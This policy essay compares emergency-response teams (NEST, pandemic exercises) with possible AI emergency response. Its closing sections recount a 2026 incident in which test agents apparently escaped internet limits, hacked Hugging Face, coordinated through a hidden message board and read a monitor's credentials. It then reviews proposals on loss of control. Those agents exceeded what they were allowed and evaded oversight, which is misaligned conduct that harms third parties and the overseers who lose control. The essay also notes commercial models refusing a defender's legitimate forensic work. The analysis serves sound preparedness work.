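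Even with volunteers, NEST had a budget of $260 million in 2023. Tilden and Boyd call this a bargain and compare it with a week of spending on missile defence. NEST's budget is hundreds of times what Sentinel has spent in a year. Much of NEST's work needs aircraft, radiation detectors and secure communications, which a team of analysts could do without.

### Hoaxes, car parks and the Super Bowl

Between 1974 and 1996 NEST evaluated more than 100 nuclear threats and incidents, but only about a dozen led to a deployment. By 1996 it could send up to 600 people and more than 150 tons of equipment, though it had never sent more than 45 people at once. It could avoid most deployments because a group at Livermore first judged whether each threat was credible. In 1979, for example, someone left a letter and a vial at a nuclear plant in North Carolina and claimed to have stolen more than 66 kilograms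 of low-enriched uranium. The theft was real, and NEST's scientists and an expert on the psychology of language correctly inferred from the letter that the writer had no technical training and probably worked at the plant. The man led the authorities to the uranium in a nearby field.

NEST was much slower to dismiss a report from October 2001, when an intelligence source claimed that terrorists might be taking a stolen nuclear weapon to New York. At first, searchers drove unmarked vans with detectors around the city day and night. They worked through a list of more than 900 warehouses, storage units and other likely places, then started again. They found nothing, but the operation continued for almost four years.

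Most of the work is more routine. NEST looks for radiation at about a dozen large public events each year, such as the Super Bowl, after its helicopters have measured the normal background. In 2024 its head, Wendin Smith, told Michigan Public that roughly once a week an unknown event required a team or a local responder had a question. One team investigated a radioactive puddle in the car park of a fast-food restaurant, where a person with a medical isotope in their body had urinated.

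These jobs give members practice in packing their equipment, working with local police and telling an alarming reading from a harmless one. An aircrew says it can be in the air within four hours. But the jobs don't teach anyone how to disarm a nuclear bomb.

### How well does NEST perform?

NEST's best public evidence comes from radiation accidents. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down at 4 a.m. one day in March 1979, and a NEST helicopter was measuring radiation around it by mid-afternoon. Tilden and Boyd write that the results helped persuade officials not to order a general evacuation, and that this "demonstrably saved American lives". It may well have, since evacuations often kill frail people, but nobody can know what the governor would have done without the data. NEST also spent months in 1978 helping to search northern Canada for pieces of a nuclear-powered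 Soviet satellite, and it measured fallout from the Fukushima accident in 2011.

NEST's experience with sophisticated bombs is less encouraging. In 1980 an extortionist left a box containing nearly half a ton of dynamite in a casino near Lake Tahoe. Technicians from NEST, the FBI and the military studied it for more than 30 hours, then used a small explosive charge to try to separate the detonators from the dynamite. The charge set off a booby trap, and the bomb destroyed much of the evacuated building. Afterwards, NEST bought better equipment for looking inside bombs and disabling them.

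In October 1994 more than 800 people from NEST, the FBI and other agencies took part in Mirage Gold, NEST's largest known exercise, and found and disarmed two mock nuclear bombs in New Orleans. The official report was positive, but in January 1995 Rear Admiral Charles Beers, the senior official responsible for NEST, wrote that the organisers had tried to "stack the deck". They had put equipment in place beforehand and leaked a bomb's location. The players had also failed to recognise drawings of one bomb's firing system, and the organisers had left out the state and local police, who would have been there in a real emergency. Beers asked for a full review, which a separate team finished in July.

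NEST has since changed how it deals with distance. From 2005 the government kept equipment in several cities so that local teams could delay a bomb until specialists arrived. NEST now trains FBI teams in more than a dozen cities to disable a bomb themselves, while laboratory experts look at images of it and advise them remotely. Other reserves could also keep a few less specialised people nearby to start at once, with the best experts helping remotely instead of travelling for two days.

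NEST is an umbrella for more than 20 programmes run by the Department of Energy and its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) (NNSA, 2024). In 2024 Smith announced that all the programmes would review their recruitment and retention every 18 November. Defense Daily's *GAO* reports that the NNSA's workforce fell from 1,991 to 1,755 between late 2024 and early 2026. Those figures count only federal employees, across the whole agency, and many NEST members work for the laboratories, so the fall does not show whether NEST has become weaker.

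Exercises continue. In June 2026, FBI agents, soldiers and airmen spent five days in Colorado collecting simulated fallout from an unexplained nuclear explosion, with scientific help from the NNSA, according to DVIDS's *Soldiers, airmen validate readiness during FBI-led nuclear forensics exercise*. But outsiders can't judge how NEST would do against a real bomb because of the secrecy, and after Mirage Gold they have reason not to rely on official praise.

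### What exercises achieve

In a tabletop exercise, people discuss what they would do. In a functional exercise, they do their real jobs from their offices while the organisers send them invented news. A field exercise also moves people and equipment. In 2017, Elena Skryabina and colleagues reviewed studies of health emergency exercises and found that participants generally gained knowledge and confidence. They found much less evidence about whether participants did better in a later emergency, which is hard to study because most exercises are not followed by one.

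The reports written afterwards also vary in quality. Several US agencies require them, but the National Academies note that there is no standard method for writing them and that worries about legal liability discourage candour.

Britain and the United States both ran large pandemic exercises shortly before COVID-19. Britain's Exercise Cygnus took place from 18 to 20 October 2016, according to Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2023). Its organisers concluded that the country's preparedness was "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic", as quoted in The MJ, a local government magazine. By June 2020 the government had completed only eight of the 22 lessons from the exercise. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken staff away from the work. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry also heard, according to The MJ, that central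 government had kept the lessons secret from local authorities, which would have had to carry out many of them.

Cygnus still helped the government pass the Coronavirus Act quickly in March 2020, because officials had drafted emergency legislation after the exercise. But the scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic, when the virus was already widespread, so nobody had to work out how to contain it early.

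Crimson Contagion, in August 2019, tested the American response to a new strain of bird flu. It involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) lists weaknesses that became familiar within months:

- HHS was supposed to lead the response but had no way to give tasks to other departments.
- It would immediately need more than $10 billion in new money, which it would have to request from Congress.
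- The country could not make enough masks, needles or vaccines, and would be unable to import enough because everyone else would want them too.
- States did not know whom to ask for supplies, or why the federal government had refused some requests.

The exercise predicted these problems very well. Congress did not approve its first large sum for COVID-19, $8.3 billion, until March 2020, the same month the federal disaster agency took over the lead from HHS. HuffPost, citing the New York Times, reports that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons. That criticism is partly unfair, because HHS's own summary is dated 9 December 2019, which left too little time to build mask factories by January, though officials could have told the states whom to contact.

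### Recent pandemic exercises

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years (reproduced in Scottish Government, 2026). Exercise Pegasus came nine years after Cygnus. On three days in September and October 2025, thousands of participants dealt with an invented enterovirus from a fictional island. According to Parallel Parliament (2025), they had to respond to its emergence, try to contain it, and then limit the damage. Pegasus therefore covered the early weeks that Cygnus had skipped. A rehearsal for Pegasus had already found problems. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reports that 17 local emergency-planning groups complained of inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources.

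The government used early findings from Pegasus in its new *Pandemic preparedness strategy* and promised a full report in winter 2026. In January a minister told the House of Lords that an exercise on recovery would follow in the summer (Parallel Parliament (2026)). Publishing the findings would avoid one of the mistakes made after Cygnus, but it would not ensure that officials act on them.

WHO has started to hold international exercises every year. Exercise Polaris, on 3 and 4 April 2025, was the first test of the Global Health Emergency Corps. It brought together more than 15 countries and over 20 health agencies and networks (*WHO brings countries together to test collective pandemic response*, 2025), with more than 350 experts (Simmons, *Exercise Polaris*, 2025). The second, in April 2026, had more than 600 experts from 26 countries and areas. WHO's *Countries showcase global health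 emergency response and coordination capacities* (2026) describes how Malaysia's team had to cope with simulated shortages of clinical and laboratory staff. A team needs to practise this if its members will all be busy at once.

The second Polaris exercise ended on 23 April, nine days before Britain told WHO about the illness on the MV Hondius. It would be useful to know whether the participating countries responded faster than the others. WHO's article on the exercise is mostly praise from participants, and it appeared before the exercise report was published.

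### How quickly skills fade

In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined results from 53 articles and found that average performance fell by about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person then does about as well as someone at the 8th percentile did right after training. Performance fell more on mental tasks than on physical ones, which is a concern for a team of analysts.

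Frequent short practice sessions help. In 2019 Robert Anderson and colleagues published a trial in which people practised cardiopulmonary resuscitation at different intervals. After a year, 58% of those who practised monthly performed it excellently, compared with 26% of those who practised every three months and 15% of those who practised once a year.

Resuscitation is a brief physical routine, so the figures will not apply directly to modelling an epidemic, but they are a reason to doubt ALERT's plan to train together only once a year. A reservist who is a statistician won't forget statistics, but she may well forget how the team shares data, who can approve a public statement and which official to ring. The team could practise these things in an hour each month and write the rest down as checklists so that nobody has to memorise it. It would still need a longer meeting for people to find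 out how they work together under pressure.

### Practising on smaller emergencies

Real emergencies are better practice than exercises in one way, because nobody can rig them in the team's favour. NEST gets this practice from its weekly calls, and the Epidemic Intelligence Service gets it from ordinary outbreaks. A reserve for global catastrophes could respond to small emergencies chosen for the skills it most needs to practise. For instance, responding to a hurricane would test how fast it can move money.

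The drawback is that the large emergency may start while the team is away on a small one. If the whole team goes on four two-week missions a year, it is away for eight weeks in 52, so there is a 15% chance of this. Sending a different quarter of the team each time would be better, because every reservist would get one real mission a year and be away only 4% of the time. Two weeks a year is also about as much as most employers are likely to accept.

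Missions of this kind also show when a team has nothing useful to do, as Sentinel's trial during Iran's attack on Israel did. This is worth learning early, but being a poor match for one emergency is not enough to conclude that a team is useless.

### How a funder can test a team

A team that exists only on paper can still have an impressive website and a long list of experts, so a funder can learn more by giving it unannounced tasks.

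The cheapest test is to call 20 reservists on an ordinary Tuesday and ask them to start work on Thursday. If each has a 90% chance of being free, 14 or fewer will turn up only about 1% of the time, so a result that low would be strong evidence that the true chance is below 90%. The test should require them to turn up and do some work, because it is easy to say yes on the telephone. Even a good result overstates how many would come in a pandemic. The funder can allow for this by sending home a third of those who come, chosen at random except that whoever is in charge must be among them, and seeing whether the rest can manage.

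The team's first task could be a past emergency with the names changed. The team would get only the information available in the first week and have two days to produce an estimate and a recommendation. The funder can then compare the estimate with what happened, though members may recognise the case. Someone outside the team should choose the case and keep it secret, because people who want an exercise to succeed can undermine it, as happened in Mirage Gold.

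The same drill can include a $10,000 payment to a new supplier abroad, which would expose the kind of delay that made EpiFor lose its dashboard. The funder should also phone a few of the officials the team lists as contacts and ask whether they would take the team's call during a crisis, since some may not remember the team.

Finally, the funder should ask for the list of problems from the previous exercise and check how many the team has fixed. A new team will fail some of these tests, and if the funder cuts off its money for that, the team will learn to arrange easier ones. Failing the same test two years in a row is a much worse sign.

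## Could response teams handle an AI emergency?

In the summer of 2026, incident responders at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, faced a harder test than a funder is likely to set. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of its newest AI agents, which are models that can use a computer to carry out a task by themselves. It had meant to keep them off the internet, but between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Neither company knew for another week that OpenAI's agents had done it.

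### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face?

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | Saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
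| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Looked into an alert and advised that the hacking test need not stop |
| 5 to 7 July | OpenAI's security responders | Found a serious break-in by the agents, repaired the damage and let testing resume |
| 13 to 16 July | Hugging Face | Detected and contained the attack, then announced it |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
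| 19 July | OpenAI's security responders | Received another alert and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Both companies | Worked out that they were investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Told the public |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. The language model it uses to sort through security alerts connected several signals that people might have dismissed individually. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected computers and replaced stolen credentials. It also hired outside forensic specialists and told law enforcement. When it announced the attack on 16 July, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not whose they were.

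OpenAI discovered almost by accident that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. When its responders began stopping the tests on 19 July, they had seen no sign of a connection to the company. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face to have them cancelled. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its attacker had stolen them, which Willison (2026) calls his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its records.

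OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its systems. Luck may also have helped. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July for reasons outside investigators could not determine, and activity then fell.

### Why OpenAI took so long

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. An alert on 27 June came 23 days before OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face. On-call staff traced the alert to the hacking test and found that the agents were leaving each other messages. They let the test continue, which is understandable because a hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity.

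The people who had seen the message board in May could have helped, but the leaders of the July response did not know about it or understand its significance. The response was good by the usual standards of a computer-security team. Responders took the damaged system offline on the day of the alert, cancelled the agents' credentials and told the software's maker about the flaw the next day. Testing resumed on 7 July. The responders had repaired the software, but the models that kept looking for flaws were still running, and on 8 July agents were back on the internet, soon using another previously unknown flaw.

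The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at weekends, as did most of the attack. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

Even the successful response on 19 July was slow compared with the agents. In the about five and a half hours between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests, the agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. Although OpenAI had full legal control of its own computers, it took ten days to switch everything off. It stopped all use and training of the model mainly responsible on 25 July, and found and shut down one more version from the same family on 29 July.

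Hugging Face wanted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attack, but the commercial models it tried first refused because their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It switched to a model it could run on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days. Hugging Face advises others to choose and check such a model before an emergency, which any response team could do cheaply.

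### Who investigated, and on what terms

OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a computer-security company, to help with its investigation. It also invited two organisations that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three of their researchers spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

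METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) acknowledges the limits of this arrangement. OpenAI chose the dates the researchers would cover and could remove non-public information. Its own investigation and planned repairs were out of scope. The researchers could therefore explain a good deal about what the agents did, but not why OpenAI took so long to recognise it, which is what other response teams most need to know. They also admit that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions about the text, though they stand by their conclusions.

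METR now wants independent investigators to have much more access, so that they can run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

### What the main proposals would create

Discussion of AI emergencies began well before this incident. In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Wasil, Smith and colleagues considered three emergencies the US government might face: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign state steals a powerful model, and someone gets past a model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. They proposed a federal office to forecast such dangers, write response plans and alert the president's advisers. The government would also run a hotline with trained staff, place inspectors inside AI companies and hold regular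 drills.

Wasil and colleagues were especially worried about the gap between noticing a danger and acting on it. In one of their examples, a junior official receives a worrying report but does not know whom to tell, or tells a senior official who doesn't see why it matters. Something similar happened inside OpenAI, even though everyone worked for the same company. OpenAI's own managers did not connect the team from May with the responders from July, but an inspector who knew both groups might have done so.

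In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 study for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues dealt only with loss of control, by which they mean the failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. They found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for starting an emergency response. They recommend that governments and developers agree on both, and that developers practise their escalation plans. Most of these recommendations give work to existing institutions rather than propose a new team.

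Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, is more specific about authority. His proposal has three phases:

1. Before releasing an advanced system, its developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the system does not pose an unacceptable danger. Any later event that weakens a claim in this argument counts as an incident.
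2. The developer reports each incident to a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency coordinates emergency containment if necessary.
3. The agency investigates, with access to the system and its documents, and can require every relevant developer to improve its safeguards.

Ortega borrowed these ideas from nuclear power, aviation and biological research, where people often have to report near misses. In 2024, for example, an American nuclear plant reported that a backup containment structure had been out of service for eight hours, though nothing suggested the reactor was about to melt down. His definition gives staff a clearer rule than asking whether an event "could plausibly" lead to disaster. But Ortega acknowledges that it also gives developers a reason to make as few claims as possible.

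A larger gap in the proposal is that it covers only publicly released systems. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Ortega notes that developers could write the same kind of argument for internal systems, and after July 2026 it is hard to defend leaving them out.

Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) focuses on catastrophes in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. If it would be impossible, no response can help, so people have to reduce the danger beforehand. Otherwise, the right response depends on whether the loss of control is accidental or adversarial. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers that can be reset quickly, like those that halt stock-market trading. A system that deliberately resists control will adapt to each measure, so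 responders need a planned series of increasingly strong ones, from isolating particular computers to shutting down networks and, in the worst case, the power supply.

He also distinguishes containing an AI system from removing the threat. If responders relax containment before removing the threat, they face the original emergency again. OpenAI's responders did roughly this when they let testing resume on 7 July.

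The Hugging Face incident was far smaller than the catastrophes Gruetzemacher has in mind, but it shows how hard his categories would be to apply. The agents deliberately worked around OpenAI's controls, as an adversary would. But they did so to pass a test, and he classes unplanned coordination among many AI systems as an accident. Responders could hardly have determined in the first few hours whether the incident was an accident.

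| | Wasil and colleagues | Somani and colleagues | Ortega | Gruetzemacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Urgent AI threats to national security | Failure of human oversight over an autonomous AI | Any event that weakens a developer's safety argument | Catastrophic loss of control |
| Detection | Interviews, a hotline and inspectors | Shared criteria and better tests | Mostly left to developers | Left out |
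| Escalation | A federal office alerts senior officials | Developers write and practise protocols | Notice within 24 hours | Three classes of severity |
| Authority | Clearer duties for existing agencies | Divided between governments and developers | An agency coordinates containment and can order repairs | National-security approval for measures against adversarial systems |
| Expertise | AI, forecasting and emergency planning in one office | Developers, outside researchers and government institutes | Agency investigators with access to the system | Mainly security engineering and infrastructure |

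Gruetzemacher leaves out detection because he thinks a response should work even if detection works badly. At OpenAI, though, it took weeks to recognise the emergency and hours to decide to start stopping the tests. Wasil and colleagues' hotline and inspectors address this failure of detection.

### Reporting an incident is not responding to it

Governments have so far made more progress on reporting. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that loss of control now appears in a California law, a US Senate bill and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compare the deadlines:

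| Rule | Deadline for telling the authorities |
|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| California's SB 53 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours for a safety incident |

The EU code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign it have to show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

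A deadline helps only after a company realises it has something to report. If the five-day limit had applied to OpenAI, and its staff had recognised the alert of 27 June as a serious breach, the report would have been due on 2 July, nine days before the attack on Hugging Face. But they did not make the connection until 20 July, so the report would have been due on 25 July, 12 days after the attack ended. California's 24-hour rule would probably not have applied, because nobody seemed to be in physical danger.

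Somebody also has to be ready to act on the report. Wasil and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a developer required to warn the US government about a dangerous capability might not have to do anything else immediately. When WHO heard about the deaths in Ituri, health workers could at least visit the hospital and collect samples. An official who received a report about OpenAI's agents would have needed people who could interpret the agents' records, and either the power to stop the tests or a way to reach someone who had it. OpenAI's account of its initial response describes roles for lawyers, security firms, researchers and the affected companies, but none for a government agency.

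China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidance from a national standards committee, updated that September, sets four levels of severity for incidents involving generative AI and tells providers how to prepare, monitor, respond and recover. But Zhang and colleagues find that China's current AI rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that much of the technical work on emergencies has yet to be done.

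OpenAI has promised to strengthen its arrangements and is adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its incident plan. The procedure will specify which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must join the response, and who may pause a system or approve its return. Specifying who may make these last two decisions may be the most useful part. On 27 June the question of whether to stop a major test went to whoever was on call, and a junior responder will hesitate to halt expensive research without clear permission.

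### Warning another country

An AI incident can cross a border within seconds, and the victim may mistake an accident for an attack. Hugging Face spent several days investigating an unknown attacker that turned out to be another company's experiment. If the victim had been a Chinese bank or an American power company, its government might have suspected a foreign state.

In September 2026 the United States announced that it had agreed with China on a channel for AI incidents. Wasil and colleagues had recommended a similar channel two years earlier. The US-China channel could be very valuable in the first hours of an incident if the official who answers can reach technical staff at the company involved. A health ministry supports each country's contact office under the International Health Regulations, whereas an AI channel would depend on what private companies noticed and were willing to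 tell their governments.

*The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* raises the question of who decides when an AI incident has become an international emergency, and who speaks to the public if false messages are spreading. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, argues that improvising everything would probably take too long. It recommends drafting commitments in advance for particular situations, such as a biological weapon designed with AI. Governments could still refuse to use these drafts, but they would not have to start by negotiating the wording.

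RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that participants also wanted thresholds for escalation agreed in advance. They considered whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, perhaps even with potential adversaries. In the United States, RAND runs exercises in which players act as the president's senior security advisers. These are useful practice for senior officials, but the most important decision in June 2026 was up to the staff on call.

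### How far outbreaks and cyberattacks are a guide

The most obvious difference between an AI emergency and an outbreak is speed, though the Hugging Face incident was slower than one might expect. The agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July and first obtained secret data from Hugging Face about three days later. Somebody on shift could have stopped them at many points. An outside reservist on two days' notice, called when the alert came on 19 July, would have arrived on 21 July, after the companies had identified the source. In an AI incident like this one, reservists would be most useful afterwards, for example to read the records. METR and Redwood's three researchers had over a thousand very long records to read and had to give much of the work to AI agents that they considered unreliable. A much faster AI system might leave no time for any team to respond, as critics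 of *Hinges and crises* argued.

Access to evidence is probably a more lasting problem. Doctors can take a sample from any infected patient, and many laboratories can sequence it. In an AI incident, the best evidence is usually on the developer's computers. Hugging Face could study the attacker's actions but could not tell which model was involved. OpenAI had the agents' records but did not know that they concerned Hugging Face. Outside experts need the developer's permission, much as WHO needs a government's, but a developer has no treaty obligation to answer within 24 hours.

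The developer may also have caused the emergency it is responding to. Stopping a test delays its research and announcing an accident embarrasses it, so it has a reason to treat an early warning as routine. OpenAI deserves some credit for telling the public within about a day of making the connection. A less candid company might have waited, and Hugging Face might never have learned who attacked it. WHO doesn't rely only on governments for news of outbreaks, and an AI response team could likewise take reports from developers' employees and customers and from the victims of attacks.

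However, any outside team needs the developer's help, because the developer knows how its systems work and can usually switch them off fastest. It is probably best to let the developer act first, while giving someone independent access to the evidence and the power to overrule a decision to keep a system running.

### The cost of switching off a widely used system

OpenAI's shutdown in July did not affect its customers, because the model mainly responsible was not on sale. Shutting down a model that hospitals, banks and software companies use every day would be much harder to justify. Suppose a one-day shutdown costs users $500 million and would avert a loss of $20 billion if the danger is real. Under the earlier activation rule, officials should order the shutdown if they think there is more than a 2.5% chance that the danger is real. If users depend on the model so heavily that a day without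 it costs them $5 billion, the threshold rises to 25%, and evidence that strong may not exist until the damage is under way.

Responders can lower the threshold for acting by starting with a smaller step than a shutdown. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked its research systems from making any outside connections, then shut down the models over the following days. A developer could similarly stop a public model from using the internet while letting it continue to answer questions. This would inconvenience far fewer people than a shutdown, though it might not be enough if the model had already copied itself elsewhere.

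Users can also prepare. Ortega gives the example of 11 September 2001, when American officials closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center. Pilots already knew how to land at another airport. A hospital that loses its AI system can switch to another, or to paper, only if it has practised doing so. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that leaders are more likely to authorise a necessary shutdown of networks or power if they expect the harm to be manageable.

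Proposals for shutdown powers, such as the AI Kill Switch Act in the United States, have to deal with these drawbacks and with systems that no company controls. When Hugging Face announced the attack, it thought the agents might be using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. If so, there would have been no developer to ask for a shutdown. A broad shutdown could also deprive defenders of the AI tools they were using to respond.

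### Are existing cyber teams enough?

There is a good case for relying on existing computer-security teams. They have staff on call, secure ways to share information and constant practice, while a separate AI emergency team might go years without work. When hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, the company contained the attack mostly by fixing flaws, rebuilding computers and replacing passwords. OpenAI agrees that security fundamentals still apply, although it expects attackers to become faster and more persistent.

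The main counterargument is that on 5 July, capable security responders found and repaired the break-in but missed the larger danger, because they addressed the software flaw but not the model that would look for another. OpenAI concluded that such behaviour may not fit the usual categories, and that responders need specialists in how models are trained and why they misbehave. Somani and colleagues also warn that firewalls and similar tools may not be enough.

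This is a reason to add AI specialists to cyber teams rather than build a parallel organisation. As a cheap first step, Wasil and colleagues suggest putting trained people on a hotline the government already runs. The specialists would spend most days on ordinary attacks, so they would know the rest of the team before an unusual one occurred. They would also need authority from the developer or the law to have a model stopped while they investigated.

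Some emergencies involving AI would need more than cyber teams. If someone uses a model to make a pathogen, health agencies will have to find and treat the patients, and if an AI accident looks like an act of war, diplomats will have to explain it. Somebody has to bring these people together and decide who leads. A small permanent office, like the one Wasil and colleagues proposed, could do that without employing technicians for every danger. In its first drill, the office could give responders the alert of 27 June, with the names changed, and see whether they would stop the test.
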